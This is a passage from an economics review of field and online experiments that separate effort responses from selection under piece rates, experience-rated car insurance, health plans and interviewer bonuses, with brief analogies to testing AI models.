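The windshield numbers could be biased. Safelite did not choose at random who switched first. If it started with branches that had better installers, some of the 0.16 reflects the order of the switch rather than hiring or leaving. The 0.20 is less exposed to this problem, but it holds only if nothing else raised a worker's output at the same time, and Safelite had recently changed its management.

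The installers' ability may also have changed. In a regression without a separate baseline for each worker, the gain was 29% at first and grew by another 26 points after a year on piece rates. Lazear takes this as evidence against a short-lived reaction to novelty and suggests that installers learned to work faster or harder, though he allows that slow workers leaving could also explain it. If they did learn, the incentive raised ability as well as effort, and an evaluator who attributed the whole gain to effort would overstate how much the installers had been holding back.

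### Planters who could not choose

Shearer (2004), in *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives*, removed selection by not letting workers choose how they were paid. A tree-planting firm in British Columbia normally paid by the tree. For the experiment, it split each of three areas of land into a piece-rate half and a fixed-wage half, and assigned nine randomly chosen planters to each system for an equal number of days. The firm told the planters it was paying fixed wages because it had not yet agreed a price for the trees on that land, and none of them questioned this.

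Over 120 planting days, the men averaged 1,256 trees a day on piece rates and 1,037 on fixed wages. After weighting by area, Shearer estimates the gain at 20%, with a standard error of about 2 points. The same men worked under both systems and none chose which one he was paid under, so the gain cannot come from better planters choosing piece rates. An AI model taking a test is usually in a similar position, since the tester sets the terms and the model can't choose different ones.

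The gain ranged from 8% in one area to 31% in another, depending on the ground. To estimate the gain elsewhere, Shearer built a model of the planters' choices, which implies an average gain of at least 21.7%.

The records for individual planters reveal more about ability. The nine planters' averages ranged from 977 to 1,190 trees a day on fixed wages, and from 1,000 to 1,470 on piece rates. Weak incentives had hidden much of the difference between the men and sometimes changed who looked better.

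| Planter | Fixed wages | Piece rates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 980 | 1,275 | 295 |
| 4 | 985 | 1,000 | 15 |
| 7 | 1,078 | 1,165 | 88 |
| 9 | 1,085 | 1,420 | 335 |

All four worked for 16 days, eight under each system. Under fixed wages, a manager would have judged planters 1 and 4 equal and ranked both below planter 7. Under piece rates, planter 1 was well ahead of the other two. With so few days, some of this is luck, and the men may not all have worked the same land. Still, a ranking made when little is at stake can be a poor guide to how people will rank when the stakes are higher.

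Planter 4 hardly responded, and we can't tell from these records whether he was already working as hard as he could or didn't care much about the extra money.

### A raise just before the work begins

Shearer's experiment measures only effort, and Safelite's records mix selection with other differences between its workers. Herbst (2025), in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, measures both effort and selection in one experiment. He hired about 3,000 people on Prolific, a website for short online jobs, to type up handwritten sentences for five minutes. All of them got $1 for taking part. A control group also earned 3 cents per sentence, with no alternative. Everyone else could choose between this piece rate and a fixed payment, which Herbst varied at random from the equivalent of $1.20 an hour to $21 an hour.

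Write Y₁ for what a worker would produce on hourly pay and Y₀ for what the same worker would produce on the piece rate. E stands for an average. The difference between people who chose hourly pay and people who chose the piece rate is then

E[Y₁ | chose hourly] − E[Y₀ | chose piece]
= E[Y₁ − Y₀ | chose hourly] + (E[Y₀ | chose hourly] − E[Y₀ | chose piece])

This is the same split as in insurance. The first term on the right is moral hazard, and the bracket is selection. The missing number is now what the people who chose hourly pay would have produced on the piece rate.

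The control group makes it possible to work this out. Suppose the control group produces $8.00 worth of typing an hour. In a group with an hourly option, 40% accept it and produce $6.90, and the 60% who decline produce $8.40. (These numbers are invented too.) Since Herbst assigned the groups at random, about 40% of the control group would also have accepted if he had asked them. The other 60% would have declined, and they presumably produce $8.40 like their counterparts. For the control group to average $8.00, the would-be accepters must produce x, where

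0.4x + 0.6 × 8.40 = 8.00

so x = $7.40. On hourly pay, such people produce $6.90. Moral hazard is therefore 6.90 − 7.40 = −$0.50, and selection is 7.40 − 8.40 = −$1.00. Together they make up the observed gap of $1.50.

This works only if an offer affects output solely through the contract people choose. A worker on $21 an hour might type faster than one on $3 because she is pleased with her pay, and comparing different offers would then confuse her mood with her ability. To address this, Herbst gave a random subset of those on hourly pay a surprise raise to $21 an hour after they had chosen but before they started typing, so that people who had accepted very different offers worked for the same wage.

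| Hourly offer | Average output of everyone | Output of those who chose the piece rate | Output of those who chose hourly pay and got the raise to $21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8.12 | $8.12 | |
| $1.20 to $3.00 | $7.99 | $8.53 | $5.65 |
| $3.60 to $9.60 | $7.92 | $8.81 | $6.93 |
| $10.80 or more | $7.77 | $8.86 | $7.47 |

As the hourly offer rises, average output rises in both of the right-hand columns but falls for the workforce as a whole. A low offer attracts mainly slow typists. A higher offer also attracts typists of middling speed, who are faster than those already on hourly pay but slower than those who stay on the piece rate. Their move raises the average of both groups. The overall average still falls because more people are now on hourly pay, where they work less hard.

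Herbst estimates that hourly pay lowers a worker's output by $0.51 an hour, or 6.4% of the average. The standard error is $0.21, so the true loss could plausibly be between about 1% and 12%. The estimate falls to $0.37 when he controls for workers' demographics. On selection, he finds that a 10% higher hourly offer attracts a marginal worker who is about 1.6% more productive. Demographics and work experience explain little of this difference, so an employer could not solve the problem by screening applicants on them.

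The effort effect is smaller than among the tree planters, whose output was about 17% lower on fixed wages than on piece rates. Differences between the jobs could explain this. Planting is exhausting and lasts all day, while anyone can keep typing for five minutes. Clients on Prolific can also reject poor work, which loses the worker her pay and damages her rating, so even people on hourly pay had a reason to keep typing. The selection effect is clearer than among the South African borrowers. People probably have a good idea of how fast they type, and nobody had screened them for speed, whereas the lender had picked clients who had already repaid.

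Herbst also looked for signs that the experiment itself had changed how people worked. If a pleasant surprise made people type faster, even a tiny raise should have had some effect, but he found no significant response to the raises. People on the piece rate might also have treated the hourly offer as a target and slowed down once they had earned that much, but their earnings did not bunch around it.

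Herbst also estimates how selection affects the share of these workers on hourly pay. In a competitive market, 59% would be on hourly pay if employers could see how productive each worker was, but only 54% would be when employers can't see this. The standard errors are 8 and 6 points, so the size of the gap is quite uncertain.

Y₀ is what someone produces for 3 cents a sentence, so it is not a pure measure of ability. It will be low for a slow typist and also for a fast one who thinks 3 cents isn't worth much effort. Both count as selection in this experiment, just as borrowers who never meant to try hard did in the lender's. Herbst kept the piece rate fixed because he was interested in hourly contracts. To tell the two typists apart, he would have had to raise the piece rate for some people after they had chosen it and see who sped up.

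## Reading effort from the timing of accidents

Few insurers would let a researcher surprise their customers with new terms, but many already change each customer's terms every year through experience rating. Experience rating raises a driver's premium after a claim and lowers it after claim-free periods. The same driver therefore has more reason to be careful in some years than in others, and a researcher with dated records can check whether she has fewer accidents when that incentive is stronger.

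### Why one claim makes the next one dearer

French law sets the adjustment. Insurers multiply the premium by 0.95 after a clean year and by 1.25 after an accident that was the driver's fault. The adjusted premium must stay between 0.5 and 3.5 times the base premium.

Suppose a driver pays a premium of €400. A year without a claim lowers it to €380 and a claim raises it to €500, so a claim costs her €120 the next year. If she does claim, a claim-free year would then lower her premium from €500 to €475 and another claim would raise it to €625. The second claim would therefore cost her €150, a quarter more than the first. The increase from the first claim also lasts, because she needs between four and five claim-free years to get back to €400.

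Abbring, Chiappori and Pinquet built a test on this in *Moral Hazard and Dynamic Insurance Data* (2003). In their theory, a driver weighs the burden of being careful against the higher premiums she would pay after an accident. As long as the premium and the deductible are small relative to her income, her best level of effort rises with her premium. Her risk of an accident should therefore rise gradually while she has no claims, as the premium falls, and drop suddenly when she makes one. If she doesn't respond to incentives, a claim should not change her risk.

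### Bad drivers hide careful ones

Raw accident records show the opposite pattern. *Separating Moral Hazard from Adverse Selection and Learning in Automobile Insurance* (Dionne, Michaud and Dahchour, 2010) uses a French survey from 1995 to 1997. Among drivers with less than 15 years of experience, 29.5% of those who had an accident in one year also had one the next year, compared with 14.7% of those who did not have an accident in the first year.

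This can happen even if accidents make drivers more careful. Imagine that half of all drivers have a 5% risk of an accident each year and the other half have a 15% risk. The drivers who have an accident in the first year are mostly from the risky half, so 12.5% of them have one in the second year, against 9.7% of the rest. Now suppose that each driver who had an accident responds to her higher premium by cutting her risk by a fifth. The 12.5% falls to 10%, which is still above the other drivers' 9.7%.

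Economists call this the problem of separating state dependence, where a past event changes how a person later behaves, from heterogeneity, where the event only reveals what kind of person she already was. Researchers can't assign accidents to drivers at random, as a tester could assign histories to AI models, so they have to find a comparison in which the lasting differences between drivers cancel out.

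### The histories 1000 and 0001

One such comparison uses only the order of years with and without an accident. *Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard in Insurance* (Abbring, Chiappori and colleagues, 2005) compares two histories of drivers who had an accident in exactly one of four years, 1000 and 0001, where 1 marks a year with an accident and 0 a year without. It uses a simplified scheme in which premiums rise after an accident and never come down.

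If a driver's risk is always 10%, the two histories are equally likely:

1000: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 7.3%

0001: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 7.3%

The same is true of a driver whose risk is always 5% or always 30%. A mix of these drivers will therefore still produce as many 1000s as 0001s, so the researcher doesn't need to know how many of them are bad drivers.

Now let the risk be 10% before an accident and 8% after it. The driver with an early accident has three careful years ahead of her, while the driver with a late one was never careful at all:

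1000: 0.1 × 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92 = 7.8%

0001: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 7.3%

An excess of early accidents is thus a sign of effort, provided that nothing else changes a driver's risk over time. This condition is hard to meet, as two variations on the example show.

| What happens to a driver's risk | 1000 | 0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Falls from 10% to 8% after an accident | 7.8% | 7.3% |
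| Falls with practice (11%, 10%, 9%, 8%), whatever her premium | 8.3% | 5.8% |
| Falls from 10% to 8% after an accident, but rises 0.3 points after each clean year | 7.7% | 7.9% |

In the third row, drivers simply get better with practice, and the excess of early accidents is much larger than the one incentives produced. The last row is closer to the real French scheme, where a clean year makes the next accident cheaper. Drivers in this row respond to incentives, but the difference has the opposite sign.

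The comparison also needs many drivers. In the second row, 10,000 drivers would produce about 779 histories of the first kind and 729 of the second. Chance alone typically shifts the difference by about 39, so a gap of 50 would be hard to distinguish from chance. A reliable comparison of these two histories would require nearly 50,000 drivers, each followed for four years, even though the effect in the example is fairly large.

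Some insurers keep only the total number of accidents for each customer, and Abbring and colleagues describe a test for this case too. It uses m₁, the share of drivers with one year on the road who have had no accident, and m₂, the same share among drivers with two years. If each driver's risk is constant, the share of two-year drivers with exactly one accident must be 2 × (m₁ − m₂). In the population that mixes risks of 5% and 15%, m₁ is 90% and m₂ is 81.25%, so the share should be 17.5%. If drivers cut their risk by a fifth after an accident, it would be 17.75%. This test compares different people, so it also assumes that drivers who started in different years have the same mix of risks. A small change in who gets a licence could easily produce the same difference of a quarter of a percentage point.

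### What the French insurer's records could show

For their main analysis, Abbring and colleagues had the exact date of each claim. They modelled the rate at which a driver makes claims at time t as

claim rate = λ × β^N × ψ(t) × e^(Xγ)

Here λ is the driver's lasting risk, which the researcher can't see. N is the number of claims she has already made in the contract year. The function ψ(t) lets risk vary over the year for reasons that affect all drivers, and the last term adjusts for visible traits X, such as age, with weights γ.

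The parameter of interest, β, is the factor by which each claim multiplies the driver's later claim rate. If β is 1, a claim has no effect. If it is 0.8, her claim rate falls to 80% of its original level after one claim and to 64% after two. Moral hazard under the French scheme implies that β is below 1.

Of the 79,684 contracts in the sample, 4,831 had one claim in the contract year and 287 had two or more. The researchers could not reject β = 1 at any conventional significance level and found no evidence of moral hazard.

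This is limited evidence that French drivers ignored their incentives, because only drivers who have already claimed can show how a claim changes their behavior, and most of the information about them comes from the few who claimed again. Suppose a driver has exactly two claims in a year. If her risk is constant, the wait before the first claim is equally likely to be longer or shorter than the gap between the two. If she becomes more careful after the first claim, the gap should tend to be longer than the wait.

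But the shift is tiny. For drivers who start with a claim rate of 10% a year and cut it by a fifth after each claim, the first wait is longer than the second in about 49.8% of cases instead of 50%. With 287 drivers, the standard error of that share is 3 percentage points. It would take about 360,000 drivers with two claims for the shift to equal two standard errors.

This is because careful driving mostly prevents second claims and hardly delays the ones that still happen. The number of second claims would be more informative if the researcher knew how much drivers differed in risk to begin with. If all the French drivers had shared the same constant risk, about 170 of them would have claimed at least twice. In fact 287 did, so their risks clearly differed, and this difference could hide a good deal of extra care after a first claim. A model with more assumptions about how λ varies can get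 more information from the same records, but the answer depends on those assumptions. The French result is better read as a failure to find moral hazard than as good evidence that there was none.

### A scheme in which the prediction changes sign

In *Better Safe than Sorry?*, Abbring, Chiappori and Zavadil (2008) studied a Dutch insurer's 20-class scheme, which allowed a better test. A new customer starts in class 2 and pays the full base premium. Each claim-free year moves her up one class, and each at-fault claim drops her by several. The table gives next year's premium, as a share of the base premium, for drivers in three of the classes.

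| Class now | No claim this year | One claim | Two claims | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (pays 70%) | 60% | 120% | 120% | 120% |
| 10 (pays 40%) | 37.5% | 60% | 100% | 120% |
| 20 (pays 25%) | 25% | 25% | 50% | 120% |

A driver in class 5 has a strong reason to avoid her first claim of the year, which doubles next year's premium from 60% to 120% of the base. After that, she is heading for the bottom class whatever she does, and a second claim costs her nothing more. In class 20, the first claim doesn't change next year's premium, but the second doubles it and the third more than doubles it again. (The insurer could also cancel a contract after three claims in a year, which the researchers ignored because it was rare.)

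Drivers who look further ahead also care about premiums beyond next year. A class 20 driver with one claim falls to class 14, where she still pays 25% but is no longer protected from a higher premium if she claims again. Abbring and colleagues therefore calculated the effect of a claim on all of a driver's expected future premiums, discounted at 4% a year. For drivers of average risk, the pattern in the table held. A first claim weakens the incentive to avoid another in the low classes and strengthens it in the high ones.

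This matters because a crash can change how a driver behaves for reasons unrelated to money. It may frighten her or teach her that she is a worse driver than she thought, and either would make her more careful in every class. Of these influences, only financial incentives would make a driver near the bottom of the scheme less careful after a claim.

The data covered 123,169 contracts and 23,396 at-fault claims, with most of the contracts followed for four years. The main test used the model

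claim rate = λ × e^(−sC)

where C is the expected future cost of one more claim, measured in base premiums, and s is how strongly drivers respond to it. (The paper calls this second parameter β as well, but here the value that means no moral hazard is 0 and not 1.) The researchers allowed for three, four or five levels of hidden risk, mixed in different proportions in each class, because bad drivers collect at the bottom.

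The estimates of s were 0.42, 0.38 and 0.40, each with a standard error of about 0.04, which is strong evidence of moral hazard. At an s of 0.4, raising the cost of a claim by one base premium cuts the claim rate by about a third.

The estimate is precise partly because the model uses every claim and every difference in incentives between classes and over time. The model also assumes that drivers understand the scheme well enough to act on its long-run costs, that they all respond equally strongly, and that their underlying risk stays constant over the years. The last assumption is doubtful for new drivers, though Abbring and colleagues got similar results when they left out everyone under 28.

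Tests that assumed less gave weaker results. These tests used only the first full year of each contract, in which 278 of 111,394 contracts had two or more claims. The researchers checked whether the gap between two claims was shorter than the wait before the first claim in low classes and longer in high classes, as moral hazard predicts. When they compared the two lowest classes with the four highest, 59% of the contracts fitted the prediction, with a standard error of 5 points. When they included all 20 classes, only 51% did. The 59% is probably due in large part to luck, because they tried 14 such groupings and 9 points above 50% is much more than incentives could plausibly produce in this kind of comparison. Another test, which compared when in the year first and second claims occurred, gave results that went slightly against the prediction. The case for moral hazard in the Dutch data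 therefore rests mainly on the detailed model.

### Driving more carefully or reporting less

Experience rating also affects which accidents drivers report. A driver with €300 of damage will pay for the repair herself if claiming would add €500 to her future premiums. When the cost of a claim goes up, she may drive exactly as before but stop reporting small accidents, which lowers the claim rate without preventing any accidents. Economists call this change in reporting ex post moral hazard. They use ex ante moral hazard for a change in how carefully people drive, which lowers the claim rate by preventing accidents.

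Abbring and colleagues used claim sizes to look for changes in reporting. In their model, a driver claims only if the damage exceeds some threshold, and she raises the threshold when claims become more expensive for her. In the high classes, second claims should therefore be larger than first claims, because drivers stop reporting the smaller losses. Among the 127 contracts with at least two claims in classes 11 to 20, second claims tended to be larger (p = 0.02 in a simple test that counts how often the second claim was larger than the first). In classes 1 to 10, there was no clear difference. Interpreting this as a change in reporting requires assuming that careful driving makes accidents less frequent but not less severe. A driver who slowed down after a crash would violate that assumption, but her second claim would then be smaller, which would weaken the pattern they found.

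The insurer also let customers withdraw a claim within six months and keep their place in the scheme. Customers withdrew 2,463 of 34,491 at-fault claims, or about 7%. These accidents certainly happened, but the drivers decided after filing to pay for them themselves. Withdrawals were most common in the middle classes, where a first claim costs the most.

At least some of the Dutch response was therefore a change in what drivers reported. Withdrawals can't explain all of it, because the main results held when the researchers included withdrawn claims. But drivers may also have left some accidents unreported from the start, and the insurer's records don't include those. The study is good evidence that drivers responded to the scheme, but much weaker evidence that they drove more safely.

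### Learning as a third explanation

In France, a claim always raises the cost of the next one, except near the limits of the scheme, so researchers can't use a change in the sign of this effect to rule out learning. A new driver who has an accident may conclude that she is worse than average and slow down, and her record will look the same as if she had slowed down because of her premium.

Dionne and colleagues tried to separate the two by also using drivers' insurance choices. Someone who discovers that she is a bad driver has a reason to buy more cover, especially if she learns it before her insurer does. The survey suited this purpose because its data came from drivers, not insurers, so it followed people who switched companies and included the accidents they never reported, about a third of the total. But it didn't record who was at fault, and only at-fault accidents raise the premium.

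The researchers ran three tests:

- Do drivers with a higher premium coefficient (the running total of the 0.95s and 1.25s) have fewer accidents? Moral hazard predicts that they do, but so does learning.
- Do drivers who had comprehensive cover last year have more accidents this year? A driver without it had to pay for her own repairs after a crash and has more reason to avoid another. Learning pushes the other way, since people who find out that they are risky both buy cover and take more care. A positive link therefore favours moral hazard.
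- Are drivers who had an accident last year more likely to have comprehensive cover this year, given their premium coefficient? This would be a sign of learning.

All three tests have to remove lasting differences between drivers, or the second could pick up adverse selection. Dionne and colleagues assumed that the hidden differences follow a normal distribution, after allowing for each driver's premium coefficient, cover and accidents at the start. They tried the method on 2,000 simulated drivers whose behaviour they had programmed, and it detected moral hazard and learning when each was present. Without the correction for hidden differences, the first test missed moral hazard that they had built in. The simulation is a useful check on the statistics, but real drivers may behave differently.

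The results on the real survey differed by experience. The p-value in the table is the chance of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one reported if there were no effect.

| Test | Less than 15 years of driving | More than 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Higher coefficient, fewer accidents | Yes (p = 0.08) | No sign (p = 0.89) |
| Comprehensive cover last year, more accidents | Yes (p = 0.03) | No sign (p = 0.66) |
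| Accident last year, more comprehensive cover | No clear sign (p = 0.73) | No sign (p = 0.48) |

Among beginners (drivers with less than five years of experience), the researchers found that an accident did make comprehensive cover more likely (p = 0.05). They conclude that beginners show both learning and moral hazard, that drivers with up to 15 years of experience show moral hazard, and that more experienced drivers show neither.

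The evidence for this ordering is thin, though the ordering is plausible because people should learn most about their driving in the first few years. The less experienced group had 1,066 yearly observations, or only about 230 accidents at its average accident rate. Only one of the supporting results is clearly significant at the usual 5% level, and a slightly different model might have changed that result. The earlier study of French insurance records found only a weak and statistically insignificant effect among inexperienced drivers.

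Experienced drivers may have shown no response simply because their incentives hardly differed, rather than because they were indifferent to money. After about 18 years of driving, more than half of the people in the survey had reached the minimum coefficient of 0.5. Their premium could not fall any further, and under French rules a first at-fault accident would not raise it. The premium test relies on differences in incentives, so it could reveal little about these drivers, who might still have responded to a penalty they actually faced.

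## When responsiveness to incentives is itself a hidden trait

The main model of the Dutch insurer assumed that all drivers respond equally strongly to the cost of a claim, but real drivers probably don't. Someone who lives next to a tram stop can cut her risk by leaving the car at home, while someone who needs it for work cannot. How much a driver changes her behaviour when the terms change is then a hidden type separate from how well she drives.

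This complication matters because people often know how they will behave and choose contracts accordingly. Someone who would see a physiotherapist every week if it were free gains more from generous health insurance than someone equally healthy who avoids doctors. Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2013) called choosing cover for this reason "selection on moral hazard" and tried to measure it in *Selection on Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*.

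### Two people with the same health

In the simplest version of their model, a person's medical spending in a year is

spending = λ + ω × (1 − c)

Here λ is the care she would pay for even without insurance, and c is the share of each bill she pays herself. Without insurance, c is 1 and she uses λ. With full cover, c is 0 and she uses λ + ω, so ω is the extra care she uses when care is free.

Suppose Dana and Ruth each know in advance that their λ is $2,000. (Real people also buy insurance because they don't know their λ, but leaving this out keeps the arithmetic simple.) Dana hates waiting rooms and has an ω of 0, while Ruth has an ω of $2,000.

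| | Spending without cover | Spending with full cover | Most she would pay for full cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Ruth | $2,000 | $4,000 | $3,000 |

Full cover saves each of them the $2,000 she would have spent anyway. Ruth also gets $2,000 of extra care, but it is worth only $1,000 to her, because in the model the value of each extra dollar of care falls steadily from one dollar to zero. If their employer offers full cover for $2,500, Ruth buys it and Dana doesn't.

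Ruth, who is insured, now spends $2,000 more than Dana, who is not. How much of that gap is moral hazard and how much is selection depends on the comparison, as it did for the lender's default rates. Ruth would have spent $2,000 without cover, the same as Dana, so if we compare the two women without cover, the whole gap is moral hazard. Dana would still have spent $2,000 with full cover, so if we compare them under full cover, the whole gap is selection. A researcher who assigned cover at random would find an average effect of $1,000 and might attribute half of the gap to each.

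The difference matters when someone uses the results to predict what a new contract will do. Suppose a firm employs equal numbers of Danas and Ruths and gives them all full cover. It then offers $2,500 to anyone who gives up her cover. Only the Danas accept, and medical spending doesn't fall, even though the random experiment suggested that each person who accepted would spend $1,000 less on care.

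### New health plans at Alcoa

Einav and colleagues looked for this pattern among employees of Alcoa, an American aluminium producer. In 2004, Alcoa began replacing its three main health plans with five new ones to curb spending. Almost nobody had a deductible under the old plans, but under the least generous new plan a family paid the first $3,000 of its bills each year. If people had kept using the same amount of care, the average share of the bills they paid themselves would have risen from about 13% to 28%. The plans differed almost only in what the employee paid and gave access to the same doctors, so a preference for a particular doctor could not explain someone's choice of plan.

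Alcoa could change a unionised worker's benefits only when the union's contract expired. The study covers about 4,000 workers a year in 28 unions, some of whom moved to the new plans in 2004 and others later. Contract dates have no obvious link to workers' health, so spending by workers still on the old plans shows roughly what the others would have spent without the change.

Under the old plans, single employees with the most generous cover spent an average of $3,130 a year, compared with $1,795 for other single employees. As in car insurance, this gap could be due to selection or moral hazard. The staggered switch to the new menu provides better evidence of moral hazard. In data from 2003 to 2006, the switch cut annual spending by $592 per employee (standard error $264), or about 11%.

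To study who responds, Einav and colleagues built a fuller model in which people also differ in how much they dislike risk. With ideal data, they could have worked out each person's ω separately by following her for many years under both menus and dividing the change in her average spending by the change in the share of costs she paid. They could then have inferred how much she dislikes risk from her choice among a continuous range of plans.

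The real data fell well short of this. The main analysis uses only 2003 and 2004, because premiums rose afterwards and few people changed plans in response. That leaves one year before the switch and one year after it, and a person's spending over so short a period depends mostly on whether she happened to fall ill. The researchers therefore assumed that the logarithm of ω follows a bell curve across employees with the same visible traits, that it can be correlated with health and dislike of risk, and that people judge their own health risks correctly. They then looked for the values that best fitted everyone's spending and plan choices.

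By their estimates, moving employees from the plan with no deductible to the one with the highest deductible would cut annual spending by $348 on average. The standard deviation is $749 and the median is only $48, so most people would hardly respond, but about a tenth would cut their spending by more than $1,000.

The people who respond most are the least likely to choose a high deductible. When premiums are set so that 10% of employees choose it, someone at the 90th percentile of ω is about 23 percentage points less likely to choose it than someone at the 10th. The equivalent difference for expected health is 24 points. The 10% who choose the high deductible would cut their spending by only about $130 each, well under half of the $348 average cut if employees were assigned to it at random.

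Some of these results are better supported than others. The timing of the switch gives fairly direct evidence that people responded to the new plans. There is also some direct evidence of selection on moral hazard, because spending fell more than twice as much among people who had previously chosen more cover, even though their share of the costs rose by less. But that comparison is imprecise.

The $48 and the $130 depend much more on the model. In the 2003 and 2004 data, a simple comparison of the two groups of workers gives a fall of $297 with a standard error of $754, which is compatible with no effect or a very large one. A bell curve in logarithms also has a long right tail, so the median was likely to be well below the mean whatever the data. And the model's formula makes cover more valuable to people with a higher ω, other things being equal. This could have been reversed only if responsive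 people had differed in other ways, such as by being much healthier.

The model also fits choices from the new menu less well than those from the old one. It predicts that 11% of the switchers would choose the second most generous plan, which was the default, but 27% did. Einav and colleagues doubt that defaults mattered much, since more people chose a different plan. But the model would wrongly treat anyone who simply accepted the default as having weighed her health and likely use of care.

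### What a split of 53% and 47% means

Powell and Goldman (2020), in *Disentangling Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection in Private Health Insurance*, compared spending in a firm's most and least generous health plans. They estimated that moral hazard accounts for 53% of the difference and adverse selection for 47%.

Like the Alcoa study, Powell and Goldman's study uses new plans that the firm introduced during the period, which changed how generous people's cover was for reasons other than their own health. Powell and Goldman used this change to estimate the whole distribution of spending under each plan, adjusting for people who left the sample. The distribution matters because a deductible gives someone with a few small bills a reason to skip a visit, but makes little difference to someone who has already passed it after an operation.

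Powell and Goldman's method also avoids assuming which price people respond to. A patient might respond to the cost of her next visit, or to the cost she expects for a visit once she has passed her deductible. Earlier studies typically picked one such price, and Powell and Goldman's statistical tests reject this simplification.

The split has only two categories, so Ruth's behaviour must go into one of them. If the 53% reflects the average response of all employees, any above-average response among people who chose the generous plan counts as adverse selection. In the example of Dana and Ruth, half of the gap would then count as adverse selection, even though the two women are equally healthy. A summary of the paper attributes the 47% to enrollees' health, which is strictly correct only if people in the two plans respond equally to cover.

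Powell and Goldman also estimate that the annual premium of the least generous plan would rise by $1,000 if everyone had to join it. The increase doesn't depend on how one labels the two parts of the gap, since the insurer pays for the newcomers' extra care whether they use it because they are ill or because they are like Ruth.

### Workers who shirk but prefer piece rates

At Alcoa, employees who responded more to insurance tended to choose more of it. Herbst found a more complicated pattern among the typists he studied. For them, an hourly wage works like insurance because it pays the same however little they type.

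His method compares groups of workers who got slightly different hourly offers. Take the earlier invented example, in which 40% of workers accept an hourly offer and produce $6.90 an hour, while the 60% who stay on the piece rate produce $8.40. Now suppose that in a group with a slightly higher offer, 50% accept and produce $6.98, and the other 50% produce $8.50. The extra 10% who accept only the higher offer must produce x on hourly pay, where

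0.4 × 6.90 + 0.1x = 0.5 × 6.98

so x = $7.30. On the piece rate, the same kind of people must produce z, where

0.5 × 8.50 + 0.1z = 0.6 × 8.40

so z = $7.90. These workers therefore produce 60 cents less an hour when they are on hourly pay. Repeating the calculation at other offers shows how much people shirk at each level of keenness for hourly pay.

Herbst found that the link between wanting a fixed wage and shirking under it changes direction. Among people who would accept a low hourly wage, those keenest on hourly pay shirk slightly more than the others, much as at Alcoa. But among people who would give up the piece rate only for a high hourly wage, those who prefer the piece rate more strongly shirk more once they are paid by the hour. Herbst suggests that people who don't mind an unpredictable income may also worry less about a bad review. If so, an employer can't assume that someone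 who chose performance pay would work hard without it.

Unlike the Alcoa estimates, this result doesn't depend on assuming a particular distribution of responses, but small errors become large ones. If the $8.50 in the example were 10 cents too high, z would be 50 cents too low, an error about as large as the average effect of hourly pay in the experiment. The actual averages for people who stayed on the piece rate have standard errors of 11 to 22 cents. Herbst reduces the noise by smoothing across neighbouring offers, but the change of direction is still suggestive rather than established.

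A reversal of this kind is another reason a pooled selection effect could be small, as the South African lender's was, even when there is a lot of selection.

### Estimating ability and the cost of effort together

Some economists use a single model to estimate both what agents can do and how much they dislike effort. This always requires assumptions about behaviour, and the number needed depends on how much the terms offered to agents vary in the data.

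Suppose a researcher knows only whether each person has dental insurance and whether they saw a dentist. The data divide people into four groups whose shares add up to 100%, so only three of the shares are independent. But even a simple explanation has four unknowns: how many people want insurance, how many would see a dentist without it, how closely those two tendencies are related, and how much insurance increases visits. If insurance affects some people's visits more than others', there are more unknowns.

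Sugawara and Omori, in *An Econometric Analysis of Insurance Markets with Separate Identification for Moral Hazard*, separate moral hazard from selection with a model equivalent to those economists use to study firms' decisions to enter a market. Applying it to American dental insurance, they find moral hazard together with advantageous selection. Perhaps people who look after their teeth are also more likely to insure them. It is hard to judge how much the finding depends on their model of how people choose without a change in insurance terms to check it against.

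Another way to reduce the number of unknowns is to assume that effort doesn't matter. In *Econometrics of Insurance with Multidimensional Types*, Aryal, Perrigne and colleagues (2024) study drivers who differ in their accident risk and in how much they dislike risk. They assume that a driver's accident risk doesn't depend on their insurance cover. The number of claims then helps reveal how accident risk varies across drivers, and drivers' choice of deductible helps reveal how much they dislike risk. But if cover makes people careless, the estimates will include some of that carelessness as if it were a lasting trait.

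D'Haultfœuille and Février (2020), in *The provision of wage incentives*, show what a single change in pay can add. They studied interviewers at Insee, the French statistics office, who got a small basic payment for each household on their list and a bonus for each completed interview. In their model, an interviewer chooses the probability y of completing an interview so that

bonus = θ × C′(y)

where θ is how costly the work is for her in her area. C′(y) describes how quickly the cost rises as she tries to reach more households, and is the same for everyone.

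If the bonus never changes, the data can't separate differences in θ from the shape of the marginal cost curve, C′. One interviewer may reach 90% of households and another 70% because their θs differ greatly and C′ rises steeply, or because their θs differ slightly and C′ rises gently. D'Haultfœuille and Février prove that any rising C′ can fit the data perfectly with a suitable mix of θs.

In 2003, Insee raised the bonus about 13%, from 20.2 to 22.9 euros. The average response rate among families rose from around 79% to 83%. Suppose that interviewers who used to reach 80% of households now reach 84%. Their θ hasn't changed, so C′ must be 13% higher at 84% than at 80%. If those who used to reach 84% now reach 87%, C′ must be another 13% higher at 87%, or 1.13 × 1.13 = 1.28 times its value at 80%. The researchers found 14 points on the curve this way. Between those points, they know only that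 the curve rises.

This works only if nothing but the bonus changed. D'Haultfœuille and Février make a good case that nothing else did. Insee did not change the pay for two other surveys that autumn, the homes on interviewers' lists were similar to those in earlier years, and greater experience didn't explain the improvement. Both researchers worked at Insee at the time and knew of no other relevant change.

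The more important assumption for responsiveness is that everyone has the same C′. Two interviewers who both reach 80% under the old bonus must then have the same θ and respond identically to the new bonus. Agents A and B from the start of the report, which both scored 0.6 but responded differently to higher stakes, could not exist in this model. The researchers say they need the assumption to identify the model.

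To compare Insee's pay scheme with others, they also needed specific formulas for the cost curve and the distribution of θ, which they chose to match the points they had found. They estimate that the simple bonus achieves 84% of what the best possible contract would. That estimate depends partly on the formulas, unlike the points on the curve. They found no sign that the higher bonus attracted better interviewers, but only 79 interviewers in this comparison had joined for the 2003 survey, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

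Jeziorski, Krasnokutskaya and Ceccarini (2016), in *Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard in a Dynamic Model of Auto Insurance*, allow responsiveness to differ between drivers with the same accident rate. In their model of Portuguese car insurance, a driver chooses her expected number of at-fault accidents a year, λ, and keeping it at that level costs her

g + θ₁ / (1 + θ₂λ)

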